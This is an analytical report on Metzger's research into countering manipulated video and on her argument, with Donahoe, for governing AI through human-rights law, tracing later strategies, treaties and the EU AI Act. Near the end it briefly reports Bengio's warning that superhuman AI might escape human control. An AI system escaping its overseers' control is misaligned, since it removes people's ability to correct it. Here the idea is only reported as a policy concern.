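Removing a video ends exposure on one platform, but people may still see it on another or on the news, as happened with a manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi in May 2019. According to Facebook's own figure, demoting a post reduced its spread by about 80 percent. WhatsApp's forwarding limits could slow a message by a factor of ten, but the most viral messages still got through. Metzger found no public research on cutting off a page's advertising income.

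Most of Metzger's evidence on belief comes from studies of false text. Warnings work better before people see a claim than after, and specific corrections work better than vague ones. In one experiment, the wording "rated false" reduced belief more than "disputed" did. Metzger suspected that video would be harder to correct, because people remember pictures better than words.

She found only two studies of manipulated video itself. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama. When the video then revealed that it was fake, more viewers were confident that it was false, but about 16 percent still seemed to believe what they had heard, the same share as when the video had no reveal. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, tested different warnings. About 70 percent of people recognised a video as fabricated when they had to click through a warning page first, compared with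 about 50 percent when the notice appeared within the video.

Metzger writes that the other 30 percent thought Jigsaw's video was real, though some may have been unsure. Jigsaw gave her the results privately, so readers can't check them. Even so, a warning that doesn't work on a substantial minority of viewers is a weak defence in a close election.

She concludes that the most effective approach is to keep people from seeing false material, whether by removing it, demoting it or putting a strong warning in front of it. This is quite different from what she had said earlier in 2019. On the podcast, asked in effect why platforms didn't just take everything down, she pointed to American guarantees of free speech and said the answer was "not censorship". Newell reports that in Miami she preferred giving context about RT to censoring it outright.

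The two positions are compatible if RT's mostly accurate journalism warrants a label and a fabricated video warrants something stronger. But Metzger appealed to free-speech guarantees too hastily. Thomas Kadri explains in the legal memo in the collection by Stanton and colleagues that the First Amendment restricts the government, while platforms may remove or keep nearly anything they like. Metzger left the ethical question of what they should remove to a companion memo.

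Her review also offers little direct support for the labels in chapter 4. It mostly covers warnings that a claim is false, whereas these labels identify a channel as funded by Russia. Viewers may ignore such a label, or trust an accurate report less because of it.

### After 2019

Bans superseded the preference for labelling RT after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western social media companies banned many Russian outlets and Russia banned Western platforms, according to *Partial Mobilization* (2023). The study also found a dramatic rise in the use and promotion of the messaging service Telegram, so the bans moved at least some of the activity elsewhere.

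Governments and companies have responded to manipulated video with a mix of bans and disclosure. MIT's *What can we do as a society?* describes a California law of late 2019 against maliciously deceptive recordings of candidates, and efforts by Facebook, Twitter and Reddit to ban malicious fakes. Paget (2024) reviewed the American rules on political advertising, thought transparency was the best approach, and proposed a public repository describing the synthetic content in each advertisement. Farid (2025), in *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media*, was still calling for "reasonable and proportional interventions".

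## The case, made with Eileen Donahoe, for governing AI through human rights

Metzger's best-known work is *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a short essay she wrote with Donahoe, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in April 2019. Donahoe and Metzger (2019) argue that nobody needs to invent new principles for AI, because human-rights law already contains them. The election report, in which they shared a chapter on international norms, appeared two months later.

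Donahoe knew this area of law much better than Metzger. Her biography on a Stanford Cyber Policy Center seminar page, *Tech and Wellbeing in the Era of Covid-19*, lists work as a technology litigator in Silicon Valley, a senior post at Human Rights Watch and a doctorate in ethics. In 2012, while she was ambassador, the UN Human Rights Council affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. The article builds on that resolution.

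The digital-rights group Access Now had already made much the same case in a November 2018 report, which Donahoe and Metzger cite. In its summary of the report, *Human rights matter in the AI debate*, the group argues that rights are universal, binding and more clearly defined than ethical principles.

### The argument

Donahoe and Metzger reason roughly as follows:

1. AI can harm people in many different ways, so the world needs a shared framework for governing it.
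2. Ethics codes from companies and professional bodies can't provide one, because they bind only those who adopt them.
3. Human-rights law has the four features such a framework needs. It puts the person at the centre, covers most of the harms, gives duties to both states and companies, and has broad international recognition.
4. The remaining task is therefore to apply that law to AI.

Metzger and Donahoe worry about harms including surveillance by facial recognition, biased training data, lost jobs and officials who can't explain a machine's decision. They fear that without common standards, countries will race to innovate and ignore the harm to others.

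Someone could share that fear and still doubt that AI needs a single framework. A biased hiring tool and an autonomous weapon have little in common, and ordinary employment law may deal with the first better than any global norm. Donahoe and Metzger don't address this objection directly, but they point out that many countries have written human rights into their constitutions and regulations. They could therefore reply that global norms set the standard and national laws implement it. That reply would defend the framework only as a common minimum, which is a more modest claim than the one they start with.

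Donahoe and Metzger are right about the limits of ethics codes. Google's AI principles don't bind its competitors, and Google can rewrite them. But human-rights law has a similar weakness. Treaties bind the states that ratify them but bind companies only indirectly. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the list of rights that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, isn't a treaty. A company that ignores the UN's standards for business may face no penalty unless a government has made them law.

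Donahoe and Metzger concede much of this. They write that no state fully complies with human-rights standards, and they call on governments to create "clear consequences" for those who break them. They also say that states that violate the norms risk censure from other countries. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* lists lack of effectiveness among recent criticisms of the approach, but defends the law as a way to hold governments and companies legally accountable. The law can do so only where a court or regulator has the power to act on it.

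### Rights, harms and duties

To show how much the law covers, Donahoe and Metzger match articles of the UDHR to worries about AI:

| UDHR articles | Right | Worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal protection and non-discrimination | Biased data and unfair automated decisions |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Weapons beyond human control, and an arms race to build them |
| 8–11 | Effective remedy and due process | Opaque decisions for which nobody answers |
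| 12 | Privacy | Loss of control over personal data |
| 19 | Freedom of expression and information | Algorithms that moderate posts and choose what people see |
| 20–21 | Association, assembly and political participation | Effects on civic groups and elections |
| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Workers who lose their jobs to automation |

Some of these matches guide policy more clearly than others. The right to an effective remedy has fairly direct consequences for an agency that uses an algorithm to deny someone benefits. The right to work gives a government a reason to care about automation, but it doesn't determine whether the government should retrain workers, tax the machines or slow their adoption.

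Donahoe and Metzger divide duties between states and companies according to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard. States have the legal duty to protect people's rights, including against companies. Companies should respect those rights by looking for risks in their products, reducing them, consulting the people affected, reporting publicly and remedying any harm. At one point, Donahoe and Metzger write that companies must "respect and protect" rights, which goes a little further than the Principles.

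The main tool is the human-rights impact assessment, a study of how a product or policy could affect people's rights. Donahoe and Metzger want developers to carry one out while they are still designing a product, when changes are easy to make. They recommend Microsoft's assessments as a model. Metzger apparently went to work at Microsoft some years later.

### A risk score in court

Donahoe and Metzger mention that some American jurisdictions use AI in sentencing and parole, but they don't work a case through. Suppose a judge receives a score, calculated by a company's software, for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. The company keeps its method secret. The judge sees a high score and imposes a longer sentence. On their approach, the analysis would go something like this:

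1. *Find the rights at stake.* If the software learned from biased police records, the score may violate the right to non-discrimination. The defendant also can't challenge a number that nobody in the courtroom can explain, which is a problem of due process.
2. *Assign the duties.* The state imposes the sentence, so it has the main duty. It should have assessed the software before buying it. The company should have made its own assessment and told the court about any risks it found.
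3. *Ask whether the state can justify the tool.* In Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren’t Yet Serious About AI’s Risk to Human Rights* (2020), Donahoe gives three tests for technology that intrudes on privacy: necessity, proportionality and legality. Applied here, they would lead the court to ask whether a less intrusive method, such as a short published checklist, would do as well.
4. *Provide a remedy.* The defendant should get a new sentencing hearing without the score, and the state should fix the software or stop using it.

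A secret score probably denies people due process even if it is accurate, and a company's promise to be "fair" wouldn't have settled the question.

An engineer trying to fix the score would get much less help. In a hypothetical case, one group of 100 defendants includes 50 who will reoffend, and a second group of 100 includes 20. The engineer makes the score equally reliable for both groups, so that 60 percent of people with a "high" score reoffend and 10 percent of those with a "low" score do. This requires giving a high score to 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Among people who would not reoffend, 32 of 50 in the first group (64 percent) then get a high score, compared with 8 of 80 in the second (10 percent).

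So the score treats the groups equally in one sense and very unequally in another. If the engineer evens out the false alarms, a high score will no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Article 2 prohibits discrimination without specifying which kind of equality matters here.

*The Promise and Perils* argues that human-rights law can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, in a summary of a paper by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, likewise points to the rich case law that courts have built by balancing rights against each other. Past cases can help a lot with secrecy and appeals, but less with a choice between two error rates, which few judges have had to make. Donahoe and Metzger admit that applying the principles to AI "will take more work" and want computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers to do it together.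 That's a fair answer, but engineers who face such a choice now still have to wait for guidance.

The example also shows how weak enforcement can be. The United States has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, but declared that its guarantees don't take effect in American courts without further legislation. The defendant's lawyer would therefore argue from the American constitution instead. Human-rights law would be a good way to think about the case, but it probably wouldn't give the defendant an additional legal claim.

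### Do countries agree on what the rights mean?

Donahoe and Metzger qualify their claim of broad recognition more than any other. They acknowledge that countries interpret and implement human rights "in vastly different ways", so agreement on the words can hide a good deal of disagreement. For example, the UDHR forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy, but a city might put up signs warning that cameras collect data in a square and not ask anyone for consent. Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* uses a case like this to argue that reasonable people can disagree about what counts as arbitrary, and that a rights-based approach needs institutions to settle such questions.

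Donahoe and Metzger reply that even governments that violate human rights often defend themselves in the language of rights, which suggests that the norms have some influence on them. They also argue that if countries negotiated a new agreement on AI from scratch, it would probably protect people less than the existing human rights framework. The second argument is stronger because it depends only on the premise that governments have become less willing to bind themselves. Donahoe told Stanford HAI that some authoritarian-leaning governments, led by China, would like to see the whole framework "go into the dustbin of history".

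A related criticism is that human rights are simply Western values. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) acknowledges this as a serious concern but quotes the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink, who found that people from the Global South were deeply involved in demanding international protection of rights and building the institutions to enforce it.

### What governments wrote in their AI strategies

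Metzger's next project on AI offers some evidence of how much governments use the framework. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020) reviews the plans in which governments set out their goals for AI. Charles Bradley and Richard Wingfield worked at Global Partners Digital, a company that promotes human rights in digital policy. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned the study. Donahoe gave feedback but wasn't an author, so the review is better evidence of Metzger's own work on AI than the 2019 article is.

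The first edition covered strategies that governments had adopted before 2020. In the second edition, Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) extended the review to March 2021, covering more than 30 states and two regional strategies, and interviewed seven human-rights defenders and experts on AI governance. That edition still lists Metzger's affiliation as GDPi, which suggests that she stayed at Stanford until at least early 2021.

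Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, but usually only in passing. Privacy came up most often, followed by equality. Almost none explained how the government would protect these rights, though many were quite specific about other matters. Denmark and the Netherlands went into more depth. Russia also promised to protect human rights, and mainly discussed the right to work.

The vast majority of countries that referred explicitly to human rights were in Europe, while East and Southeast Asian governments tended to write about ethics or "human-centric" AI. This is awkward for the 2019 article, because if governments recognised human rights as the natural framework for AI, more of them would presumably have used it. Bradley and colleagues suggest that some European governments didn't mention rights because they took them for granted. They also warn that some governments may mention rights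 only to make a strategy look legitimate.

They recommend that governments commit to specific steps, create incentives to respect rights, set up ways for people to complain, and bring human-rights experts into the drafting. They also provide a tool for checking a strategy against these standards.

### Harms that rights don't capture well

The defendant in the sentencing example is an easy case because one decision affects one victim. If a recommendation algorithm instead left millions of voters slightly worse informed, no single voter could show that anyone had violated their rights. Donahoe and Metzger would point to the right to political participation, which gives a company or regulator a reason to look for such effects in advance. But it's much harder to see who could claim a remedy afterwards.

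Inequality raises a similar problem. The Global Solutions Initiative notes that human rights largely don't address how much inequality a society should allow. AI could make a few people enormously rich without violating anyone's rights under Article 25, as long as everyone else kept an adequate standard of living.

Three months after the article was published, Canca (2019) rejected, in *AI & Global Governance*, the general idea of replacing ethics with the UDHR as a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem. Chatham House, a British think tank, treats ethics and human rights as complementary and says neither can substitute for the other. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* replies similarly to the complaint that rights neglect animals and nature, arguing that one can insist that human rights matter without saying that nothing else does.

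This criticism counts against the 2019 article, in which Donahoe and Metzger write that AI's challenges "do not require new normative principles". It counts much less against the review that Metzger co-wrote a year later, which treats human rights as a "floor" that governments may build on and new ethical ideas can add to.

### Artificial general intelligence

In 2019 Donahoe and Metzger set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that would match or exceed human reasoning, saying it "may never exist". They weren't unusual in this, as even in 2021 Bradley and colleagues wrote that most AI performed only one task or a small range of tasks.

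The remark looks badly dated by late 2026. General-purpose models are so widely used that the EU regulates them as a category, and people argue about whether the best systems already count as AGI or how soon one will. In 2026 the *Journal of Democracy* reissued the article in a collection, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, next to an essay by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio warns that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge within a few years, with no guarantee that people can control it.

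Most of the 2019 argument holds whether or not AGI is close, since a secret risk score is just as objectionable either way. But human-rights law handles loss of control over AI poorly. The right to life gives states a reason to prevent a catastrophe but doesn't specify how. An impact assessment helps only if developers can foresee what a system will do, and a remedy may come too late. Bradley and colleagues found "human control" of technology less clearly linked to human rights than privacy or non-discrimination.

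Some human-rights advocates dislike the emphasis on existential risk. Access Now, in its *UN Global Digital Compact*, describes the influence of organisations focused on that risk as a threat to governance through human rights.

### Rights in AI law since 2019

Two major pieces of AI law now refer to human rights, though there's no evidence that the article influenced either. European institutions were already moving in this direction when the article was published in April 2019. An EU expert group published ethics guidelines grounded in human rights that same month.

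The first is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, Japan and the EU, but not China or Russia.

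Only the EU had ratified the treaty, in May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU isn't a member, so all three were still missing and the treaty wasn't in force. The treaty also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply its principles to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Companies' duties, which Donahoe and Metzger counted among the strengths of the human rights framework, were evidently still hard to agree on.

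The EU's AI Act goes further because it binds companies directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. That ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so some sentencing scores would probably count as "high-risk" instead. *Article 27*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before using them. This legally required assessment is close to the impact assessment that Donahoe and Metzger wanted.

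In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. In *Between Duty and Discipline*, Hasib and Eko (2026) see a wider gap between the Act's strong commitments to dignity and rights and the managerial methods meant to carry them out.

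One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that developers could follow to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
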